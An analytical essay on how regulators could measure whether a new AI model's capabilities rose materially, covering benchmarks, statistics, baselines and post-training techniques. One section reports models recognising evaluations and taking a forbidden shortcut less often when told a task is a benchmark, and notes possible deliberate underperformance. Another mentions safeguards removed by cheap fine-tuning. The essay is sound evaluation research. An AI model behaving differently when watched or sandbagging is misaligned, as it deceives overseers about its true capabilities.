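The measures give different dates for when AI progress sped up. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, and METR's time horizon by 40 percent that October. OpenAI's loss barely changed in those months. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In 2026 the pattern reversed. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that loss broke sharply from its trend while the ECI and METR's own capability index, the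 MCI, did not. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use additional output tokens.

A law that used loss would therefore have been triggered rarely in 2024 and often in 2026, while a law that used the index would have been triggered more often starting two years earlier. The index is better for a rule meant to cover what models can do, because it includes the effects of post-training. Loss is more useful as an early warning, because the developer can measure it before post-training begins and before anyone knows what the new model is good at.

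### General and hazard-specific measures

An AI model can get much better at one dangerous skill while its measured general ability rises only slightly. If a regulator averages 20 benchmarks, and a model gains 30 points on virology and nothing on the other 19, the average rises by only 1.5 points. Item response theory doesn't solve this problem because it assumes that one underlying ability explains the scores. A jump on a single test therefore looks more like a poor statistical fit than a change in the AI model.

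Progress is uneven. Epoch AI compared four measures and found no acceleration on one of them, an index based on the WeirdML benchmark. In this benchmark, models have five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such tasks.

Hazard-specific measures test the dangerous skill directly. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a trial in which novices carry out a simulated sequence of steps towards a biological weapon, some of them with access to a model and some without. The result is the uplift:

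uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Suppose 5 percent of novices succeed alone, 10 percent succeed with last year's model and 25 percent succeed with the new one. The uplift has grown from 5 percentage points to 20, so the increase relevant to a law is 15 points. Uplift is closer to actual harm than the other units are, and a court could understand it without statistical training. But it is slow and expensive to measure, because every trial needs new volunteers.

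The part of the scale that matters also depends on the hazard. If an attack requires ten steps in a row, and a model gets one try and can't correct its mistakes, then a model that succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time completes the attack 11 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it completes the attack 35 percent of the time. A rise from 50 to 60 percent per step only raises the total from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, so the same ten-point gain on the test adds far less danger there.

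The argument for keeping a general measure is that nobody can list every hazard in advance. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 and says that "we may not be testing for them today". A law could use both kinds of measure, with a threshold for general ability and a lower one for each named hazard. Crossing any one threshold should be enough, because a law that required a model to cross both kinds would not cover the virology model in the example.

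### The choice of baseline

The choice of baseline can affect the measured increase more than the choice of unit. The four Claude Opus models released between February and July 2026 are a good example because Epoch AI scored them all on the same index. Their predecessor, Opus 4.5, scored 149.97. The table gives each model's gain over four possible baselines.

| Release | ECI | Over the previous Opus | Over Opus 4.5 | Over the last Opus examined | Over the best earlier model from any company |
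|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | 154.98 | 5.01 | 5.01 | 5.01 | −0.09 |
| Opus 4.7, April | 155.93 | 0.95 | 5.96 | 0.95 | −2.62 |
| Opus 4.8, May | 157.73 | 1.80 | 7.76 | 2.75 | −3.98 |
| Opus 5, July | 161.59 | 3.86 | 11.62 | 6.61 | −0.89 |

With a five-point threshold, a regulator that compared each release with the previous one would have examined only Opus 4.6, which exceeded the threshold by 0.01 points. It would then have missed a further gain of 6.61 points spread over three releases.

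Using Opus 4.5 as a fixed baseline would have led to four examinations. In effect, the rule would cover every model above 154.97, even one that adds almost nothing to its predecessor. The baseline model also has to remain available for new tests. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer public.

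A frontier baseline would not have triggered an examination of any of these models, because each was behind a competitor's model when it was released. No model from any company in Epoch's September data has beaten the previous best by five points since OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The largest step since then was 3.16 points, but the frontier rose by almost 20 in total. This baseline also exempts companies that are catching up. DeepSeek's V4 Pro gained 5.94 points between its April and August versions but was still more than seven points behind the leader. A regulator can ignore such a model if it cares only about abilities that are new to the world, but not if it also cares about how many people have access to a dangerous ability.

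The industry frontier can also hide changes at individual companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments that began in 2024, argues that the acceleration that year was OpenAI's. Anthropic's best scores began to rise faster only in late 2025. A regulator tracking the industry frontier would have noticed OpenAI's change at once, because OpenAI was leading, but might not have noticed Anthropic's until Anthropic caught up.

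The last fully examined model, which Anthropic once used as its baseline and Google DeepMind still does, works best here too. With that baseline, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 would each have been examined after a gain of at least five points. But the drafter still has to decide which models count. Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5 in June, with a score of 162.48. If the regulator had examined it, and the baseline were the company's best examined model instead of the last examined Opus, Opus 5 would have scored below the baseline and needed no examination. That would be reasonable if Fable 5 were better at everything dangerous, but a general index can't establish that.

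## When is a measured increase real, and when is it material?

Before a rise in a benchmark score triggers a legal duty, a regulator should know whether chance could explain it and whether it is large enough to matter. A one-point gain on 50,000 questions is probably real but may be trivial, while an eight-point gain on 50 questions may be luck, though it would matter a great deal if real.

### Standard errors and paired comparison

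A benchmark score is partly luck, because different questions would have produced a slightly different score and a model may answer the same question differently the next time. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool. If a model answers a share p of n unrelated questions correctly:

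standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose an old model scores 80 percent on 500 questions and a new one scores 83 percent. Their standard errors are 1.8 and 1.7 points. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares, or about 2.5 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from −1.8 to +7.8 points. The interval includes zero, so the new model may be no better than the old one.

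This calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. Suppose they had the same result on 465 of them, while the new model gained 25 that the old one got wrong and lost 10 that the old one got right. Each gain counts as +1, each loss as −1 and every other question as 0. The standard error now depends on how much these differences vary:

standard error = √(variance of the differences / n) = √(0.069 / 500), or about 1.2 points

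The interval is now 0.7 to 5.3 points, which is clear evidence of an increase. Likewise, 35 tosses of a fair coin would split 25 to 10, or more unevenly, less than 2 percent of the time.

Pairing reduces the standard error most when the two models agree on most questions. If the new model had correctly answered 60 questions that the old model got wrong, and missed 45 that the old model got right, the increase would still be three points, but the standard error would be 2.0 points and the confidence interval would include zero. A regulator therefore needs both models' answers to each question, which developers' announcements rarely include.

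A result is less certain than it looks when the test questions are related. In DROP, a reading test, many questions concern the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for these related questions tripled the standard error of one model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The standard error nearly doubled on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages. If it doubled to 2.4 points in the paired example, the three-point increase would no longer be clearly distinguishable from chance.

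Many tests are too small to reliably detect the differences a legislature might choose as thresholds. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a test needs 969 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true three-point difference between two models. In another of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect only differences of at least 13.2 points if each model answers each question once, or 7.5 points if each answers ten times.

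Miller advises against removing the variation between attempts by making the model always give its most likely answer, because this changes the behaviour being tested. For example, it could raise the expected score of a model that usually leans towards the right answer from 67 to 75 percent without any change to the model's weights. If a clause specified the benchmark but not how the model chooses its answers, the same model could show an eight-point increase.

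### Many benchmarks, many false alarms

A regulator that tests models on many benchmarks and acts on an increase in any one of them will have many false alarms. If a model hasn't improved, the 95 percent confidence interval for its change in score on a benchmark will still lie entirely above zero about 2.5 percent of the time. With 20 unrelated benchmarks, the chance of at least one false increase is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40 percent. The chance is lower if the benchmarks overlap, as most do.

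The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each benchmark. With 20 benchmarks, an increase would have to exceed about three standard errors instead of two. The paired example, at about 2.6 standard errors, would no longer count. This is a serious drawback if the regulator is looking for a jump in one dangerous skill, because the stricter threshold is more likely to miss it.

A better approach is to retest the model on fresh questions from any benchmark where its score rises. An unimproved model has only a 2.5 percent chance of repeating the gain by luck, so the overall false-alarm rate falls from 40 percent to about 1 percent. The regulator would need a reserve of unused questions, but it would not have to ignore moderate gains.

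### Saturation of established benchmarks

Standard errors measure only chance variation, so they can't correct for a bad test. Requiring "established" benchmarks may not exclude bad tests either, because a benchmark may no longer measure capability well by the time it is established. An early draft of SB 1047 used similar wording, referring to benchmarks "commonly used" for leading models.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 were saturated. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest anyone has reached. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated. Many of the 60 would count as established on any reasonable definition, because a benchmark taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five such reports.

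The count of 29 depends on how the study measures uncertainty. Its index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the standard error of that gap:

saturation index = e^(−(gap / standard error)²)

A saturation index near 1 means the models are hard to tell apart. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, instead of the number itself, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. If the best model scores 83 percent on 500 questions and the fifth-best scores 80, the index is 0.94, which they class as very high saturation. With the full number of questions, it is 0.22, which is low. Across all 60 benchmarks, switching to the full number hardly changes the ranking, but only 18 percent of the benchmarks stay in the same class. The finding that benchmarks become saturated with age is therefore more reliable than the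 exact share that are saturated.

Keeping test questions secret may help less than people expect. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear advantage for private tests, but their sample included only four, too few to settle the matter. Benchmarks curated by experts did take longer to saturate.

Under a capability rule, saturation mostly causes missed increases, because a worn-out test leaves little room above the baseline score.

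### Leaked answers and faulty questions

Faulty tests and leaked answers can make an increase look larger or smaller than it is. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects, became a standard test for new models after its release in August 2024. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests then check whether the change works.

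OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Many of the tests required details that were missing from the task description, such as a particular function name.

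Those faults affect about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If no model could solve them without inside knowledge, a model lacking that knowledge could score at most about 84 percent. The best model had already scored 80.9 percent, so a successor without inside knowledge could not have met a threshold of a ten-point increase.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized details of each task. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 points of its score, slightly more than the best score rose over the previous six months.

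OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found that 15 to 24 percent were unsolvable.

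If 30 percent of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored 80 percent, so models must have passed some of the broken ones. One reason is that some tests accepted incomplete fixes. Another is that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, which is why the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

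Faults like these matter more for a legal threshold than for a ranking of models. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examined 35 published runs on a benchmark with 98 graded stages of software work. In 25 stages, a test required a name or file location that the model had not been given and could not infer. Units of code with such a requirement failed in 80.6 percent of runs, against 48.4 percent for comparable units without one. Removing the affected tests changed the models' scores but left their ranking much the same. A buyer choosing the best model could accept that change, but a regulator applying a threshold needs to know whether a gain was nine points or eleven.

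A law could therefore require evidence that a benchmark works instead of requiring that it be established. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail, including checks for leaks, any hidden requirements, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would be especially useful for judging whether an increase is real. If a model gains 12 points on the full benchmark but only two on the cleaner subset, most of the gain probably comes from the faulty tasks.

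### Construct validity

Even a benchmark with no leaks or mistakes may not measure the ability in its title. Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed how 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences handled it. It warns that weak links between tasks and the abilities they are supposed to measure can lead to policies that lack robust evidence, and it provides a checklist for designing better benchmarks.

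*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two ideas from the social sciences that a regulator could use to check whether an increase is real. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same ability give similar results. Discriminant validity means that the results distinguish that ability from others. If a new model gains 12 points on one mathematics benchmark but nothing on three other mathematics benchmarks that still have room for improvement, the gain is probably specific to that benchmark. If the model gains 12 points on mathematics, history and virology alike, it may simply have become better at following exam instructions.

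Requiring several benchmarks to agree is an easy check that would prevent one odd result from triggering a ban. It wouldn't prove that the increase is real, because several tests could draw on the same leaked material.

### Elicitation

Better elicitation can raise a test score even if the model is no more capable. Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's best performance, for example by giving it tools, more time or a carefully written prompt. Suppose an old model scored 60 percent last year, and a new model scores 70 percent with improved software for running the test. If the old model scores 68 percent with the new software, only two of the ten points come from the new model.

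When test conditions change, a regulator can retest the baseline model under the new conditions, if that model is still available. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives every model the same simple command-line set-up instead of using each developer's own. This makes the comparison fair, but it may understate what a model can do with the tools its customers use.

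The best approach is to report each model's score in a common set-up, which shows how much the model has changed, and in its own best set-up, which shows how much the available ability has changed. A rule concerned with danger should give more weight to the score from the best set-up, because criminals won't limit themselves to a standard one.

### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) covers a pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026). We can't tell from this figure whether the model acted on that possibility, or how much any score would have changed.

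There is some evidence that a model's awareness that it is being tested affects its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's own audits, in which investigators look for signs of this awareness inside the model. They connected it to a specific choice the model made in 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

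A small experiment shows how this could distort a comparison between two versions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34 percent, an improvement of 23 points. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark, the rates were 53 and 7 percent, which doubled the measured improvement to 46 points. The experiment used a single task and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

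These findings are mostly about conduct, but they matter for measuring capability because a shortcut can earn points for a task the model didn't solve, and a model could underperform on purpose.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. In AISI's simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, models were much less likely to consider that they might be in a test than in the standard version of the same tool. Testers can also measure whether models can distinguish tests from real use, as *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) did for four models. A regulator could require this check for both models in a comparison. If the new model recognises the test far more often than the baseline did, that may explain part of the difference in their scores.

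### How large is material?

An increase can be real without being material, and sometimes there isn't enough evidence to tell whether it is either. The table shows four possible results under a five-point threshold.

| Measured increase | 95% interval | Is it real? | Is it at least five points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.4 to 1.6 | Yes | No |
| 3 points | 0.7 to 5.3 | Yes | Probably not, but possible |
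| 7 points | 5.5 to 8.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 points | −2 to 18 | Not shown | Not shown |

A law has to say how to treat an increase whose confidence interval includes the threshold. If an increase counts as material only when the whole interval is above the threshold, a developer benefits from small, noisy tests. If it counts unless the developer shows that the whole interval is below the threshold, the developer has a reason to test thoroughly. This stricter rule suits a duty to notify, because a false alarm does little harm. For a ban, the regulator should probably have to show that the increase exceeds the threshold.

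The legislature still has to choose the number. One option is to base it on *past jumps between model generations*, counting an increase as material if it is larger than, say, 90 percent of them. This is easy to calculate and could be used to check a developer's own description, such as the "striking leap" in benchmark scores that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports for Claude Mythos Preview. But each benchmark would need its own number. At the average pace of improvement, a ten-point gain took about six weeks on SWE-Bench Pro but would have taken ten months on SWE-bench Verified.

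Past jumps also show only which increases are unusual, and those may not be the dangerous ones. If progress speeds up and the legislature keeps updating the figures, ever larger increases will count as ordinary.

*Expert judgement* can take account of things that a score leaves out, such as whether a model now does work that used to require a specialist. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on research into more than 30 leading systems, uses human experts as a point of comparison. A legislature could similarly treat an increase as material if it takes a model from below a qualified professional's level to above it. But experts disagree, and may be swayed by a developer's publicity or by knowing which model they are judging. It would be better to have them set the threshold before the tests than to ask them afterwards whether an increase feels large.

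The third option is to link the threshold to *a specific harm*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has separate thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. For hacking, testers can use a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to break into. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a range called Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

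By the usual statistical standard, that result might not count as an increase. Suppose the older version had failed ten times. If the two versions were equally good, there would still be about an 11 percent chance that all three successes came from the newer one. But the danger is that the model can complete the attack at all, and one genuine success shows that it can. A regulator should check the record of the successful attempts for shortcuts or faults in the simulation. If at least one success is genuine, the regulator should treat the increase as material even if the exact success rate remains uncertain.

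A threshold tied to harm is the most defensible, because the regulator can explain why crossing it matters. For harms nobody has listed in advance, the regulator could set a threshold on a general capability index, based on past jumps, and attach a mild consequence to crossing it, such as a duty to run more specific tests.

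## How much do the exempted techniques add to what a model can do?

Exempting a technique is easiest to defend if it adds little to what a model can do. Training on human preferences and adjusting a learning rate mostly fit that description. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers does not, and fine-tuning can add nothing or a great deal, depending on the data.

### Compute-equivalent gain

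Before the first reasoning models, Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would have the same effect as various methods of improving a model after pretraining (*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, 2023). Most of the methods matched the effect of increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some matched an increase of more than 20-fold. Any fine-tuning involved typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute.

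The multiple is called the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model trained with 10^24 operations scores 50 percent on a quiz, and 60 percent with web search. If a model without web search would need 5 × 10^24 training operations to score 60 percent, web search has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on that quiz.

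The third step is the hard one because developers rarely train the larger model for comparison. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results, which often gave only a minimum for the gain. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20. In other cases they fitted a trend. On one mathematics test, about 200 times as much compute raised the score by 20 points, while a better way of training the model that checks solutions raised it by eight. If equal multiples of compute add equal numbers of points, the gain is 200^(8/20), or about 8.

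These figures depend heavily on the benchmark. Toolformer also had a translation tool but didn't get significantly better at translation, so its gain there was about 1, which means no improvement. A very high figure can mean that extra compute hardly helps. If ten times the compute adds one point, a technique that adds three points has a gain of 1,000. For one model fine-tuned on scientific papers, the estimates ranged from 5 on a school mathematics test to 1,700 on a harder one. Davidson and colleagues consider some of their own estimates implausibly high. Researchers may also be tempted to publish results from the tests on which their methods look best.

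*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from a method as a function of training compute rather than a single number. A method might have a gain of 2 on a small run and 10 on a large one, so a result from a small experiment may not apply to a flagship model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measured some gains directly by training a small version of GPT-2 with and without particular methods. This avoids the guesswork in published comparisons, but the model had about 165 million parameters (weights), far fewer than any leading model has.

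An exemption worded "to the extent that" would require calculating a technique's share of an increase, and compute-equivalent gain is an obvious unit for this. It would rarely be precise enough to settle a close case in court. But a compute-equivalent gain of 5 is larger than the fourfold rise in effective compute that once triggered full testing at Anthropic. A gain that large on one benchmark isn't a gain in general ability, but it is hard to dismiss as negligible.

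### Fine-tuning

Research on how models work internally gives some support to the view that fine-tuning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. In 2024, Prakash and colleagues studied how a model with 7 billion parameters keeps track of which object is in which box. Versions fine-tuned on arithmetic and other material did this better than the original, but they used largely the same internal mechanism. The study covered only one small model and one simple skill.

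Even if fine-tuning only strengthens existing mechanisms, the effect on performance can be large. METR (2024) tested successive versions of GPT-4 as agents on 195 tasks, which included repairing a server, solving programming puzzles and answering questions using the web. The base model succeeded on about 5 percent and the June 2023 version on about 30 percent, an improvement comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Fine-tuning accounts for only part of this improvement, which came from all of OpenAI's post-training. METR also spent only a day or two finding good prompts for the base model, which might have done better with more effort.

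The data can matter more than the technique. In one case that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, Google fine-tuned its PaLM model on 118 gigabytes of scientific text, processed to keep the mathematical notation that ordinary data cleaning often removes. The fine-tuned version with 8 billion parameters beat the original with 540 billion on two hard tests of mathematics and science, although the larger model had used about 67 times as much training compute. The fine-tuning took about 10 percent of the pretraining compute, and its effect is hard to describe as an adjustment of tone or format.

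In another case, a model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a computer checked the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those that worked. This used about 0.04 percent of the original training compute and improved the smallest model more than training it with 22 times the compute would have. The comparison overstates the gain because the baseline had no fine-tuning for programming. The procedure is very close to reinforcement learning with automatic checks, so a drafter who exempts fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning would have to say which one it counts as.

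The clearest evidence that fine-tuning can add new abilities comes from distillation, in which a model is trained on the outputs of a stronger one. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this improved the model about as much as 10 times more training compute would have, while using only 2.5 percent of the original training compute. Distillation can't improve the best model, because there is no stronger model to train it on. But an unqualified exemption for fine-tuning would let a developer with a weaker model catch up quickly without triggering the rule.

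Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, fine-tuned a small model on 200 expert demonstrations of answering questions with a search tool. On questions that required one search to build on another, such as finding the nationality of a film's director, the original model solved 77 out of 100 in at least one of 64 attempts, while the fine-tuned model solved 73.

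Some of the most dangerous fine-tuning adds almost no ability that benchmarks measure. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service, for less than 20 cents. A rule based on higher benchmark scores would probably miss this change even if it didn't exempt fine-tuning.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

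RLHF comes closest to being a routine technique that changes a model's manner more than its ability. The classic example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made in 2022 by fine-tuning GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions and then applying RLHF. The two stages together used about 0.3 percent as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining.

Based on human judges' ratings, Davidson and colleagues calculated a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions. But the model had been trained specifically for what the judges were asked to rate. On many standard language benchmarks, it showed little or no improvement over GPT-3. The main exceptions were one test of truthfulness and two of summarizing, on which a version with 1.3 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a gain of more than 130.

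These exceptions are abilities that people can easily judge and that a base model may have without using them reliably. So a regulator who wanted to exempt one form of reinforcement learning could make a reasonable case for this one, provided the baseline model had already had similar training.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which produced the reasoning models, has a much larger effect on measured ability. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve to the pretraining compute and test scores of a family of OpenAI models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart, o1. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several models and benchmarks, the central estimate of this multiple,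 called the compute-equivalent gain, was about 10, with a range from 1 to 100.

The extra training probably used less than 20 percent of the original compute. If a downstream developer could do as well, it would stay below the European Commission's threshold for treating a modified model as new, which is one-third of the original compute.

Some of the gain comes from the time that a reasoning model spends thinking before it answers. Epoch AI separated this effect from that of reasoning training by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can work with or without extended thinking. It assumed that the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally. The two effects multiply, so if the total gain is tenfold, each contributes a little over threefold. Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain, and it is not sure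 which models share the same pretraining.

About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others rose by more than five points. Scores rose a lot in mathematics but very little in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken. A plausible reason is that computers can't check a short story the way they can check a calculation.

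Developers now treat reinforcement learning as a main way to improve models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. An exemption for reinforcement learning could therefore cover much of the improvement from one flagship model to the next.

### Whether the abilities are new

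Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. Most of them use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts has a 73 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, and a more than 99 percent chance in 256. If training raises its success rate to 50 percent, its ordinary benchmark score rises greatly, but the base model could already find the answer by trying often enough.

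*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using tasks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The training usually made models more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt without extending the range of problems they could solve. When the models had tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook the trained ones. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Distillation, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

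One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and finds that the training then helps at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the solutions to some of the hardest questions themselves. In one set, the base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 questions it had answered. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. Luck can't explain their programming results, because code seldom passes a full set of tests by accident.

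A better objection concerns how developers usually run the training, with the model making about eight attempts at each problem. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that even one success in eight suggests a success rate of about 12.5 percent, which makes success within 256 attempts almost certain. More training on that problem can't improve the pass@256 score, but it can make the model repeat its most common solutions and stop trying the unusual ones that would have solved other problems.

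Their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model fits this account. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, the single-attempt score rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while the score for 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. During training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but the total fell because it stopped solving even more. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, the score for 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

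Researchers also disagree about how a model could learn from problems it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such problems provide no successful reasoning to reinforce, so the model needs outside help. Chen and colleagues' version also penalizes wrong answers, which may push the model towards approaches it would otherwise rarely try. The model may also occasionally solve a problem even though it failed all eight attempts in one set.

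Tool use may be different, because an agent can gather information it didn't start with. Zhai and colleagues used the same 200 training questions for reinforcement learning as for fine-tuning. With up to 64 attempts at each of 300 test problems, the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved 251 and the base model solved 243. On the 200 problems that involved searching, the agent solved ten that the base model couldn't and failed two that the base model solved. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training didn't include, the agent solved three that the base model couldn't and failed three that it solved.

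Still, failing 64 times doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 53 percent chance of failing 64 times in a row. Some of the "new" abilities in these experiments may therefore be ones the model already had but rarely showed.

Research on the models' internal workings is also divided. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that the training changes the model's final choice of output but leaves its internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features related to reasoning that were almost inactive early in training and clearly active by the end. Both could be right, since they examine different things.

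*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) offers a sensible way to resolve the dispute. It argues that reinforcement learning creates a capability when it is part of a larger process that searches, interacts with an environment or brings in new information. When it only changes how often the model gives answers it could already reach, it draws out an existing capability. The same technique can therefore do either, which is a problem for a law that exempts techniques by name.

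Longer training may also change the result. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a test on 30 problems in which a base model solved 20 within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed. The team cancelled a planned longer run because of this result, but they had not tested ProRL, a method that uses prolonged training on varied tasks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that ProRL steadily extended what models could do on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks but reached a plateau on others.

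Yue, Chen and Zhai all used models far smaller than the leading ones, so their results are weak evidence of how much a frontier developer gains from a very large run. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that reinforcement learning *never* adds abilities, and it supports the claim that much of the gain, at least in ordinary runs on mathematics, is in reliability.

For a regulator, the dispute matters mostly for prediction. If training could only make existing abilities more reliable, a tester could give the base model hundreds of attempts at each dangerous task and learn the most that later training could produce. That test gives no upper limit if training can also add abilities. Either way, reliability should count as a capability. A criminal with no expertise can't tell which of 256 recipes for a poison is correct, so a model that gives the correct one every time is much more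 dangerous than a model that gives it once in 256 attempts. The difference is smaller for hacking, where an attacker can often run all 256 attempts and keep the one that works.

### Hyperparameter search

The gain from a hyperparameter search depends mainly on how bad the original settings were, and it's usually modest on a model that experts have already tuned. The gu-log blog post *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on nanochat, a small language-model project that he considered well tuned. The agent found a further 11 percent improvement, and its changes also worked on a model with twice as many layers.

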